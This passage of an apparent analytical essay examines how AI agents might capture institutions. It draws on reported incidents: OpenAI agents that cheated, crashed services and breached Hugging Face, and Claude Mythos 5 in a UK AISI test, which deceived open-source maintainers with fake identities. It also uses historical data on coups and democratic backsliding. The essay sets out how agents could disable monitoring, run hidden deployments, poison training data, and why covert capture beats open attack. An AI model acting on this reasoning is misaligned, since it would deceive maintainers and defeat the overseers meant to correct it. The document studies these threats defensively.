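The first step requires agents to start other agents without a person launching them. Cotra thinks agents with an employee's access could do this and also switch off the monitoring. The new agents' only task might be to help the others cheat. She imagines 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 of them, using too little of the company's computing power for anyone to notice easily. For comparison, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for a single test. She thinks agents will quite likely be able to set up a lasting, hidden deployment within six months of the interview, unless security improves dramatically.

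Companies frequently train new models, so a rogue deployment would soon have more capable ones to work with. It could send each new model instructions for joining the group, or corrupt the training data so that the model favoured the group from the start. The newer agents of 19 July did neither, but they found and used what earlier agents had left behind, which showed that a group's work can outlast the agents that did it.

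Rogue agents could then gain control of AI development, because companies are already handing more of their research to AI. The agents could tamper with monitoring tools, or with the AIs that staff use to investigate anything odd. Cotra points out that such sabotage would be hard to recognise, since AI analysts already make strange mistakes. A researcher who noticed that a summary left out an important finding might just blame sloppy work.

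The final step depends on the AI companies' customers. Cotra expects governments and armed forces to come to depend on the leading companies' models. If they do, whoever controlled the models would influence all these customers at once. Steckler and Cotra disagree about whether that influence would amount to command of an army, and the events of July provide no evidence either way.

### Why the company is worth more intact

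In this scenario the agents would need the company for almost everything. Its technicians replace broken chips, its managers buy electricity, and its researchers build the next model. Customers pay for all of this and install the company's AI in their own offices. Cotra thinks the leading AI companies are the best places in the world for an AI to gain power, partly because so much computing is already there. An escaped copy would have to find chips in what she calls "the hardscrabble world of the outside".

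Rogue agents could gain more computing by secretly using a few of a company's chips than by openly seizing all of them. Suppose a company has a million chips and the agents secretly use 1% of them. In a year they would get 10,000 × 365, or 3.65 million, chip-days of computing. Openly seizing every chip would give them a million chip-days each day, so they would have to hold the data centres for nearly four days to gain as much. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff began stopping the test within six hours of the alarm. The secret 1% would also grow whenever the company bought more chips.

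Like Thompson's skimming AI, such a group would gain more by taking a small share than by wrecking the company, because its hosts would keep paying to expand what it was using. But the agents' behaviour shows that dependence doesn't always lead to restraint. In early July they crashed the service that carried their own messages. Each agent gained from using it and none was held responsible for the damage, so they behaved more like Olson's roving bandits than his settled one. An organised deployment might show more restraint. By the second week of July, agents were already deciding who could use some shared resources and when.

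More restraint would make the agents harder to notice. The crash finally made OpenAI shut down the first board, and a group that kept every service running would give staff no such reason to act. People would have to look for smaller signs, such as computing that no one had requested for a project or accounts that no employee had opened.

### What sceptics say

Many sceptics think the incident was an extreme form of cheating and shows no interest in power. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this view, the remedy is to stop giving persistent agents impossible tasks and to reward them for admitting when they can't complete one. OpenAI found that its model could be over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during ExploitGym when run with the instructions and software that ordinary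 ChatGPT users get.

This is a good reason not to treat the July agents as would-be rulers, but it is less reassuring about later ones. A hundredfold drop helps less if a company later runs a hundred times as many agents, and companies will still want to test models without the usual protections. Cotra also suspects that the agents ignored people only because the paper they read described an automated scorer. If it had described human reviewers, she thinks the agents would probably have put the same effort into deceiving them. Nobody outside OpenAI can test this, because the company has locked the main model away. Wijk and colleagues were told that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it either.

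Others object to describing software as if it had desires. Some readers of Patel's article about the incident complained that he was treating code as a civilisation. Cotra replied that people usefully talk about what an ant or a company wants without supposing that it thinks like a person. She agrees that human comparisons can mislead. The agents wrote of "sacrifice", for example, but many that volunteered for risky experiments already expected to fail the test and had little to lose. One agent that invented a type of experiment backed out when its own turn came. Cotra's path requires agents to keep working for the group after their own tasks are over, though it doesn't require heroic loyalty. The July runs were too short to show whether agents would do this.

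Before he read the reports, Patel believed that a large conspiracy would be fragile because a single informer could expose it. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.5% chance of telling someone, the chance that none would tell was 0.995^1200, or about 0.2%. Either the true chance was much lower or the agents' choices were closely linked. Patel favours the second explanation because nearly all the agents were copies of one model in the same situation. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data, but they raised their objections on the board, which no human was reading.

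Patel suggests using independently trained models as monitors, because they would be less likely to go along with the other models. Cotra doubts that weaker, openly available models could keep the strongest ones in check, though she thinks a model that rival parties had audited and trusted might help with investigations.

Patel thinks AI may not start rapidly improving itself until the 2030s, which would give people more years to notice a rogue deployment. Cotra accepts that a slower pace would help but points out that the agents could wait as well. Waiting would be risky for them because they would have to stay hidden through several generations of models and many changes to the company's software, and nobody has shown that agents can do that.

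Better monitoring should shorten the time such agents have. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its strongest models when they use tools in tests. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For the most severe alarms, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If staff had applied that rule on 27 June, they might have stopped the test a week before the crash. But OpenAI designed these measures after studying this incident, and agents that stopped reasoning in readable English would be much harder to monitor. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents.

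Even a thoroughly captured company could lose its customers if somebody discovered the capture and made it public, which would block the last step of Cotra's path. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's classified work, though for other reasons. In July the agents attacked an outside company, which then announced the breach. Patel wondered whether anyone would have heard about it if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI. METR has documented 44 cases of agents defying users, escaping tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Cotra told Patel that AI companies have no standard or compulsory system for reporting such cases.

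## Pressure on the people who run open-source software

In the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI in a British government test tried to get malicious code past the people running a small software project. The project was open source, which means anyone can read the code, reuse it and propose changes. A maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, decides which changes to accept. Companies and governments then install the result, usually without checking it. Such a project is a small institution, and anyone who gets a bad change past its maintainer can reach everybody who installs the next version.

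### Four days in July

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the government, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. Anthropic, which developed Claude Mythos 5, reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that nine of those 10 runs used that model, out of 43 runs with it in total.

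In the most serious run, AISI's instructions mistakenly put the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried what was allowed and failed. It then concluded that a machine in the test downloaded software from a public project, and that it could get into the machine by corrupting that project. The project belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test.

Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change and emailed the maintainers, posing as a human user. An outside developer examined other code it had uploaded and warned the maintainers that this code was malicious. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), a news report on Anthropic's findings, the model then invented a second person, who vouched for the change by email and in public. When a reviewer pointed out problems, it called them an "honest mistake" and pretended to fix them while trying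 to add the malicious code again (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). A maintainer refused the change, but Mythos 5 was still pressing for approval when it used up its computing budget.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. On 28 July, three days after agents first acted outside the test, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and discovered the attack. They stopped every run within an hour. AISI later worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the people they had contacted. AISI concedes that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on human vigilance.

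Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing filters. AISI partly agrees that its own choices made them possible. The faulty instructions also gave the model a reason to look for another way in. But agents misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct, and nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone.

### Telling the model that its target was real

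Mythos 5 called the people it was deceiving "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed that, the incident would reflect a factual mistake more than a willingness to manipulate people. AISI (2026) examined whether it did in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published on 23 October, and Anthropic ran its own tests. Both replayed the run without real internet access.

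*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the full technical account, describes replays that began just as the model was about to submit the malicious change. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays.

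The researchers also stopped the model and asked it about the attack directly. Once it had about four pieces of information, it answered more than half the time that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. The model could therefore judge the attack correctly when asked and still carry it out. An explicit order prevented attacks much more effectively than information did. When the summary also contained a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays, which is still a lot for a direct prohibition.

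Anthropic's replays suggest that a reminder that real people are involved does more to prevent an attack than to stop one. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the run. This fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might get hurt. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests a kind of "momentum" as the explanation. If so, a maintainer's protest would do little to stop such a model, because the maintainer learns of the attack only after it has begun.

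When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for doubting it. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although it was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all supporting the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning", but say they would need information about the model's training to be confident of the cause.

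This makes an attack harder to notice. Someone checking the model's reasoning for bad intentions might find only an agent that appears to be doing an authorised exercise. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident for this reason.

### Whether newer models are safer

AISI then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether other models would also attack outsiders. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

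| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The newer Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5, including in Anthropic's replays, where they began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed. AISI is less sure, because the newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might treat a real maintainer differently.

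OpenAI's models moved in the other direction, from no attempts by GPT-5.5 to attempts in about a third of runs by GPT-6 Astra. But Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its behaviour may be a poor guide to how it would treat real people. GPT-5.5's lack of attempts is not very reassuring, because it held back mainly on the grounds that the attack looked impractical, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or outside the task. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's attitude might find fewer practical obstacles.

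### Two years inside XZ Utils

A human attacker had already shown what a more patient approach could achieve. XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools that comes with most versions of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021 someone calling themselves Jia Tan began sending him small, useful improvements.

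In the spring of 2022, other accounts started complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow, and urged him to share control. Collin answered that he had been unwell and that nobody paid him for the work, and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a larger role. By the end of the year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in 2023 began publishing new versions. The complaining accounts then stopped posting. They probably belonged to the same person or group, but nobody has proved it or publicly established who Jia Tan was.

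In February 2024, 28 months after that first contribution, Jia Tan published a version containing a back door that could eventually have given its makers access to an enormous number of servers. A second malicious version followed in March, while Jia Tan and at least one other account pressed the organisations that distribute Linux to adopt the new code.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door while testing the speed of a database. He noticed that logging in to his machine took about half a second too long and traced the delay to XZ Utils. He published a warning on 29 March, five weeks after the first malicious release. Within about a day, the main distributors told users to return to older versions and GitHub suspended the project's page. The back door had mostly reached test versions of Linux, so few organisations had to repair anything important.

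Regaining full trust in the project took longer. Jia Tan had made hundreds of contributions, and people had to consider whether any of the others were malicious. Collin took back control and published a clean version at the end of May. If Freund had not investigated a half-second delay, the back door would probably have spread to the versions of Linux that companies rely on, and removing it would have been far more disruptive.

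### Why the gatekeeper is worth more than the project

| | XZ Utils | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the attempt | Over two years | At most four days |
| What the attacker wanted from the maintainer | A share of control | Approval of one change |
| Role of the other identities | Complaining that the maintainer was too slow | Vouching for the change |
| Result | Two malicious releases | The maintainer refused |
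| Who noticed | An engineer outside the project | An outside developer, a maintainer and AISI's security staff |

Neither attacker had anything to gain from damaging the project, which was valuable because people trusted it and would install whatever the maintainer approved. If XZ Utils had stopped working, distributors would have replaced it or kept an old version. Jia Tan therefore had a reason to be a good maintainer for two years, much as rogue agents inside an AI company would have a reason to keep the company in business. Mythos 5 needed little from people except the maintainer's consent. Driving the maintainer away would not have helped it, because an abandoned project accepts no changes.

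Jia Tan's aim was more ambitious and harder to recognise. A maintainer can inspect a suspicious change and reject it, but someone who becomes a maintainer no longer needs anyone else's approval to make changes. The advice to share control seemed sensible, since a project that depends on one tired volunteer is fragile. Requiring a second person's approval, as Torges suggests for military orders, would have protected XZ Utils only if that person had been someone other than Jia Tan.

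Mythos 5 acted too hastily to win that kind of trust, and it kept pushing after people exposed it. But later agents could continue its work, as they did at OpenAI. During AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to work with others and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Agents may also threaten a maintainer's reputation. Anthropic describes an agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular graphing tool, to make him accept code he had rejected.

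An AI could also pressure maintainers across many projects at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each maintainer has a 1% chance of giving way and a 5% chance of exposing the whole campaign. If the AI approaches 100 maintainers, the chance that at least one gives way is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and the chance that at least one exposes the campaign is 1 − 0.95^100, or over 99%. Approaching many projects would therefore suit an AI that needed only one quick success, but an AI that wanted to keep control for years would do better to choose a few projects and behave well in them.

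Mythos 5 tried to mislead both maintainers and the AI coding assistants they use. If volunteers with too much to read let those assistants approve changes, an attacker would no longer need to persuade a person.

### From a hobby project to a ministry

Mythos 5 was trying to get a piece of test data, and there is no sign that it tried to gain lasting control of the project. Jia Tan did gain lasting control but was, as far as anyone knows, human. Together, the cases make it plausible that an AI could capture a software project through its maintainer, but neither is an example of this.

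A ministry or a bank would be much harder to capture in this way. Collin gave authority to someone he knew only through messages, whereas a bank checks who its employees are and usually divides control of large payments among several people. A ministry is overseen by auditors and courts and bound by laws, and an official who gives in to pressure can often decide only a small part of a matter. Control of XZ Utils might have let an intruder into a ministry's computers, but it would not have made civil servants obey the intruder.

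Open-source projects are easier to check than a government ministry, however. Freund didn't work on XZ Utils, but he could investigate it without anyone's permission. He had the software on his own machine, could compare it with an older version, and could publish his findings for others to confirm. An outsider who suspected that an AI had been slanting its advice to a minister usually couldn't see the advice, and would have no earlier version of the minister's decision to compare with the current one.

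## How human seizures of power are noticed and reversed

People have taken over countries hundreds of times, though no AI ever has. Political scientists have recorded both coups, in which plotters try to seize power openly, and slower seizures, in which an elected leader takes over the courts, the broadcasters and the election office. These records are the best available evidence on how open attack compares with capture, although every usurper in them was human and depended on other people.

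### How coups are counted

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an open and illegal attempt by soldiers or other powerful people inside the state to remove the country's leader. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne combined 14 earlier lists, checked the doubtful entries against newspaper archives, and found 457 attempts in 61 years, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that uses an updated version of the dataset, counts 245 leaders removed by coups by 2024.

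About half of open seizures of power have lasted at least a week, but that figure doesn't measure how many lasted for years. The Soviet plotters of 1991 count as failures because they kept Mikhail Gorbachev from power for only three days. The officers who overthrew Mauritania's government in 2005 count as successful, even though they later held elections and banned soldiers from standing.

An AI's odds could be better or worse than even. Human plotters choose when to strike, so they probably expected most of these attempts to succeed, and about half failed. An AI with better information and the patience to wait for a better moment would make fewer such mistakes. But coup plotters usually begin with some soldiers who obey them, and an AI might have none.

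Coups are also much less violent than the open attacks in stories about AI. Most are bloodless, so the rest of the army, the civil service and the public are still able to resist. People would find it far harder to respond to an AI that had released a virus. The coup figures are therefore better evidence that people notice an open seizure quickly than that they could defeat a violent one.

Powell and Thyne's dataset leaves out the cases most like institutional capture. It excludes plots and rumours, takeovers that stayed within the law, and 52 "self-coups", in which a leader already in office seizes extra powers. An AI that quietly gained control of a president would not appear in their figures. They left out plots partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. A president who wanted emergency powers could similarly claim to have discovered a hostile AI, and after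 a few false alarms people might ignore a real warning.

### How often slides into autocracy are reversed

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg scores how democratic each country is on a scale from 0 to 1. It calls a substantial, sustained fall in this score "autocratization". In a January 2025 policy brief, V-Dem counted 99 episodes of autocratization that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Of these, 64 began after 1993, when coups were less common than in the 1960s and 1970s. In recent cases, elected leaders have usually dismantled democracy gradually while keeping up an appearance of legality. People seeking power have thus moved towards capturing institutions, though other things changed too, including the end of the Cold War.

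Democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 recent slides with a known outcome, or 84%. This doesn't mean that capture works more often than a coup, because a coup attempt enters the records as soon as it begins, whereas a slide enters only after a country's score has fallen substantially. So a leader who tried to control the courts and soon gave up would not count as a failure.

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) examines how often countries recover from slides toward autocracy, whether they began as democracies or autocracies. A slide counts if the country's democracy score falls by at least 0.1 in total. A recovery counts if the score then rises by at least 0.1, starting within five years of the end of the slide. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) uses the same data to examine how many countries that returned to democracy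 kept their new score for another five years.

| | 1900 to mid-1990s | Mid-1990s to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Slides that had ended | 158 | 46 |
| Slides followed by a recovery | 66 (42%) | 32 (70%) |
| Returns to democracy that lasted five years | About 82% | About 10% |

Recoveries have therefore become more common but much less durable. The 70% is probably too high, because it excludes 40 slides that were still under way at the end of 2022. Quickly reversed slides enter the figures sooner than those that drag on. If all 40 began after the mid-1990s and none is ever reversed, the share falls to 32 out of 86, or 37%.

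The 10% figure may be too pessimistic, because Bianchi and colleagues count a recovery as lasting only if the country's score falls by no more than 0.05 over the next five years. That is half the drop V-Dem requires for a new slide. Still, the only two countries that passed this test after 1994, Mali and Malawi, both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

A failed recovery can also lead to a better one later. Sri Lanka's voters removed President Mahinda Rajapaksa in 2015, but his loyalists stayed in many institutions and obstructed reform, and his brother won the presidency in 2019. Mass protests drove the brother out in 2022. By 2025, according to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the country had its highest democracy score ever. In Zambia, by contrast, the opposition won the 2021 election and restored democracy, but by 2025 the new government had rolled back enough rights that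 V-Dem again classified the country as an autocracy.

Bianchi and colleagues blame such relapses partly on officials and laws left over from the old regime. In Poland, the Constitutional Tribunal and a president allied with the previous government blocked many of the new government's reforms after the 2023 election. An AI could leave similar holdovers, including officials it had helped promote, flaws it had hidden in software, and newer models it had trained. Some of these would be harder to identify than Poland's holdovers. OpenAI took ten days to find the last known version of the models behind the July attack, even though those models had barely tried to hide from people.

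### What helped people recover

V-Dem's brief finds that most of the recent democratic recoveries involved some combination of independent courts, fair elections, a united opposition and mass protest. Each of these gives people a source of power that the leader doesn't control. Institutions that don't depend on the AI might help against it in a similar way, such as a court that doesn't use it to research cases or an election office that counts paper ballots by hand.

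Leaders' own mistakes have also helped reverse seizures of power. In the rare cases where democracy survived a slide toward autocracy, the would-be autocrat had typically mismanaged the economy or become involved in a corruption scandal. Other leaders have called a referendum and lost it. A capable AI might make few such mistakes. The captured government in *AI 2027* presides over an economic boom, so voters have none of the usual reasons to vote anyone out.

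A quick response seems to matter a great deal. On average, people in the successful cases halted the slide about four years after it began and reversed it after about six. When V-Dem published its brief, no democracy except possibly Bolivia had regained its earlier score after a slide of more than ten years. V-Dem concluded that reversal after that long is "close to impossible".

Hungary is a test of this claim. Viktor Orbán won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and used it to rewrite the constitution and reshape the courts, the state media and the electoral system. Voters removed him on 12 April 2026, after 16 years. Axios's *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026) reports that the party of his opponent, Péter Magyar, won 138 of 199 seats. PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) adds that the party won 53% of the vote and needed 133 seats to amend the constitution.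 With six fewer seats, it could have formed a government but could not have amended Orbán's constitution on its own.

Winning the election didn't give Magyar control of the rest of the state. In June many of Orbán's appointees were still in office, including the president, Tamás Sulyok (Szelényi, *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains*, 2026). Szelényi thought Magyar had to repair the damage quickly and prevent a populist comeback while respecting the constitution. In July he moved to dismiss Sulyok and the head of the Constitutional Court. Jaraczewski called this move perilous but necessary in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (2026). Both officials had gone by the end of November. Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026) observed that Magyar was dismantling the captured state with tools that Orbán had built.

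Hungary shows that voters can remove a ruler after more than a decade of institutional capture, though the country's institutions may never fully recover. But Hungarians knew who was in power, the election was still fair enough for him to lose, and he accepted the result. Voters could not directly vote out an AI that secretly advised both parties, and it might remain in place after a change of government.

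### Measuring capture that breaks no law

Researchers who study firms have spent over 25 years trying to measure influence that the people who hold it would rather hide. They use the term "state capture" when a narrow group takes control of the institutions that make public policy. *State Capture and Inequality* (2021), from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, contrasts this with administrative corruption. A company that bribes an inspector to overlook a fire regulation commits administrative corruption, while a company that gets parliament to write the regulation in its favour has captured part of the state. The second company may never break the law because, as the development organisation R4D points out, captors can make legal what would otherwise be illegal.

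The term "state capture" was first applied to business owners in former communist countries, where the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development surveyed other firms about it. In late 1999, interviewers met owners and managers in 22 countries, visiting 125 to 150 firms in most of them and 550 in Russia, according to *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*. The survey measured capture only indirectly, but firms could describe how bought laws and decrees affected their business without having to prove who had paid for them.

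The survey also showed why capture is hard to end. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann's *Seize the State, Seize the Day* found that in countries where capture was common, firms that took part gained more secure property rights and faced fewer obstacles, while firms that only paid petty bribes got no such benefits. The firms that benefited then had a reason to defend the system and the money to do it.

Later researchers tried to measure capture without relying on interviews. The World Bank's *State Capture Analysis* recommends looking for combined evidence that a firm has political connections, receives favours in laws or their enforcement, and performs unusually well. *State Capture Matters* presents an index of capture in 172 countries over almost three decades, meant to give early warning. Rich countries do relatively worse on this index than on ordinary measures of corruption, so a government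 with honest officials may still be captured.

These methods would work only partly for an AI. The survey relied on firms that knew they had lost out, but a minister who received slanted advice might think it was excellent. Investigators could instead check whether a government's decisions kept giving an AI more chips, weaker monitoring and fewer rivals. However, the same decisions would also enrich the company that owned the AI, so the pattern wouldn't show whether the AI or the company's shareholders had captured the government.

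Unlike people who study human lobbyists, investigators could give a copy of the AI the same question a thousand times, changing one detail, to see whether its advice shifted when its own interests were involved. They would need a copy of the right version and would have to keep it from suspecting a test. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

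### Four steps to a reversal

Before people can take back control from an AI, someone has to notice what it is doing. Enough people must then agree about what is happening, be able to act together, and be able to endure the losses that removing the AI would cause. A failure at any of these steps can leave the AI in power.

Noticing can take years even when the evidence is public. V-Dem added ten countries to its list of autocratizing countries in 2025, and it dates the start of Croatia's decline to 2012, Cambodia's to 2015 and Togo's to 2016. Cambodia's yearly declines were marginal but added up to a substantial one. V-Dem waits for a large total change before it lists a country, so local critics may well have complained much earlier. An AI could exploit the same caution by making many small changes. A lucky discovery might still expose it, as the half-second delay exposed the back door in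 XZ Utils.

Agreement is harder when the evidence is technical or each side distrusts the other. In Brazil, many people still believe former president Jair Bolsonaro's false claim that his opponents rigged the 2022 election. An AI with millions of users could hinder agreement without convincing them all that it was harmless. For example, it could tell one party's supporters that the accusation against it was a trick by the other party, or suggest to officials that they wait for another study.

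People who agree may still be unable to act. Lula da Silva defeated Bolsonaro with the backing of nine parties. V-Dem found that broad coalitions like this one helped in many recoveries, and that divided oppositions helped the autocrat. Against an AI, the coalition would have to include the people who could disconnect it, such as data-centre engineers and grid operators. Its members would also need a way to communicate that the AI couldn't read or block.

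The last step depends on how much people have come to rely on the AI, since switching off a system that runs hospitals and payments could kill people. Outsiders can make this step easier. The European Union had frozen about €16 billion of Hungary's funds over breaches of the rule of law, which gave the country a strong financial reason to undo Orbán's changes. If a government were afraid to shut down its AI, another country could offer it a replacement AI or emergency food and medicine.

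### A worked example

The chance of a reversal is the product of the chances of the four steps, each estimated as if the earlier steps had succeeded. All the probabilities below are invented. They compare an AI that attacks openly and kills many people with one that quietly captures institutions.

| Step | Open attack | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices in time | 100% | 40% |
| Enough people agree | 90% | 50% |
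| They can still act together | 20% | 80% |
| They can bear the cost of removing the AI | 90% | 60% |
| **Chance of reversal** | **16%** | **10%** |

With these numbers, the open attack is easier to reverse than capture, even though it leaves people much less able to act. Everyone would know that a war had begun, and few people would want to keep the attacker running. Capture leaves nearly everyone alive and able to work, but they usually never find out that they should act.

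Fairly modest changes can reverse the order.

| Change | Open attack | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| Better monitoring raises the chance of noticing capture from 40% to 70% | 16% | 17% |
| Trusted investigators raise agreement about capture from 50% to 90% | 16% | 17% |
| Backup systems raise the chance that people can bear the cost from 60% to 95% | 16% | 15% |
| A stronger attack cuts people's chance of acting together from 20% to 10% | 8% | 10% |
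| A weaker attack raises it from 20% to 50% | 41% | 10% |

The last two rows matter most to an AI's decision. An AI that still needs human power crews must avoid killing too many people, and the survivors would control its electricity. If that gave people a 50% chance of acting together, an open attack would be four times as likely to be reversed as capture. A self-sufficient AI could strike much harder. If it cut people's chance of acting together to 2%, they would reverse the attack less than 2% of the time, and the AI would be safer attacking than hiding. The example therefore supports the idea that dependence makes capture more attractive, as long as the AI expects to stay hidden.

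These figures measure only whether people regain control, not how many die, which could matter more. People might repel an open attack but lose half the population. If they never discovered a capture, they might live comfortably for decades, or until the AI no longer needed them.

### How time changes the example

People would have more than one opportunity to notice a capture. A 40% chance of noticing is roughly what they would get from a 10% chance each year for five years, since 1 − 0.9^5 is 41%. If the AI needed people for longer, they would have more time. Once someone had noticed, the other three steps would all succeed 24% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6), so over T years the chance of reversal would be

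0.24 × (1 − 0.9^T).

This passes the open attack's 16% after about 11 years if people remain equally able to respond. Suppose instead that the 24% shrinks by a tenth each year, as people lose skills and more services come to rely on the AI. In the table, people get only one attempt.

| Years before the AI stops needing people | People's ability to respond stays the same | It shrinks by a tenth each year |
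|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 16% | 11% |
| 20 | 21% | 12% |
| No limit | 24% | 13% |

In the right-hand column, capture is harder to reverse than the open attack, even with unlimited time. Most of the chance of reversing it comes in the first few years, much as it did in the recoveries V-Dem studied. Keeping AI dependent on people for longer would therefore achieve little if people were losing the skills and organisation they needed to use that dependence.

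### What people keep, and who defends the AI

The best argument that people could recover from capture is that they would still run the infrastructure and institutions. Engineers would know how to operate the power stations, and courts, unions and newspapers would still exist, even if the AI influenced them. An AI that needed tens of millions of workers could not easily replace those who went on strike. Human autocrats also depend on workers, and large, united protests helped to reverse many of the slides towards autocracy in V-Dem's data. Survivors of a massacre, by contrast, might have no working telephone network to organise with, though their enemy would be clearer.

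However, the AI could use the same years to end its need for people, which human autocrats rarely can. Orbán still needed voters, officials and taxpayers in his sixteenth year, but an AI that had spent 16 years building robots might not need anyone. Orbán's removal after 16 years is therefore only weak evidence that people could remove an AI after that long.

Capture also gives the AI human defenders. In a captured economy, millions of people could benefit from keeping the AI in power, including shareholders, well-paid construction workers and politicians whose careers depended on its advice, whereas hardly anyone would benefit after an open attack. Most of these people would not know they were defending a hostile system. Like the firms in Hellman and colleagues' survey, they would be protecting a good income, and the AI could pay them more if it expected trouble.

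Even the people who exposed the AI might want to keep it. Bianchi and colleagues found that parties elected to restore democracy often hold on to the powers they inherit. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 on a promise to limit its powers, and three years later he dismissed the prime minister and tried to install Rajapaksa in his place. A new government could promise to remove the AI, then find it useful for monitoring opponents or drafting popular budgets. It might announce that engineers had fixed the problem and leave the system running. If the engineers were wrong, a misaligned AI would still be in place, and the new government would be protecting it.

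### The point of no return

Kokotajlo has argued that people pay too much attention to the day an AI takes over, meaning the day when AIs are firmly in political control, giving people orders and monopolising violence. The point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to prevent the takeover, matters more and may come well before that day.

In *AI 2027*, people probably lose their last chance to stop the AI about two and a half years before it attacks. There can be a similar gap before an open attack even if the AI hasn't captured any institutions first. In Yudkowsky's scenario, people lose their last chance when the microscopic factory starts working, but nobody notices anything until they die. If an AI's abilities grew enormously within days, it would not need politics, and the last chance might come before it left the laboratory.

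An AI's capture of institutions might become gradually harder to reverse, without a single day that marks the point of no return. In the example where people's ability to respond shrinks by a tenth each year, someone who discovered the AI in the first year would have a 24% chance of leading a successful reversal. The chance would be about 9% for someone who discovered it in the tenth year and about 3% in the twentieth. None of them would see a sudden change, and the government might look the same throughout.

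The idea of a point of no return is useful because it draws attention to earlier decisions, such as whether to close the last office that can work without AI. But nobody can reliably tell when that point has passed. In 2025, V-Dem's rule that democracies almost never recover after ten years would have suggested that it was too late for Hungary. The following year, Orbán's opponents won with record turnout. They would have lost if they had believed the rule and stayed at home.
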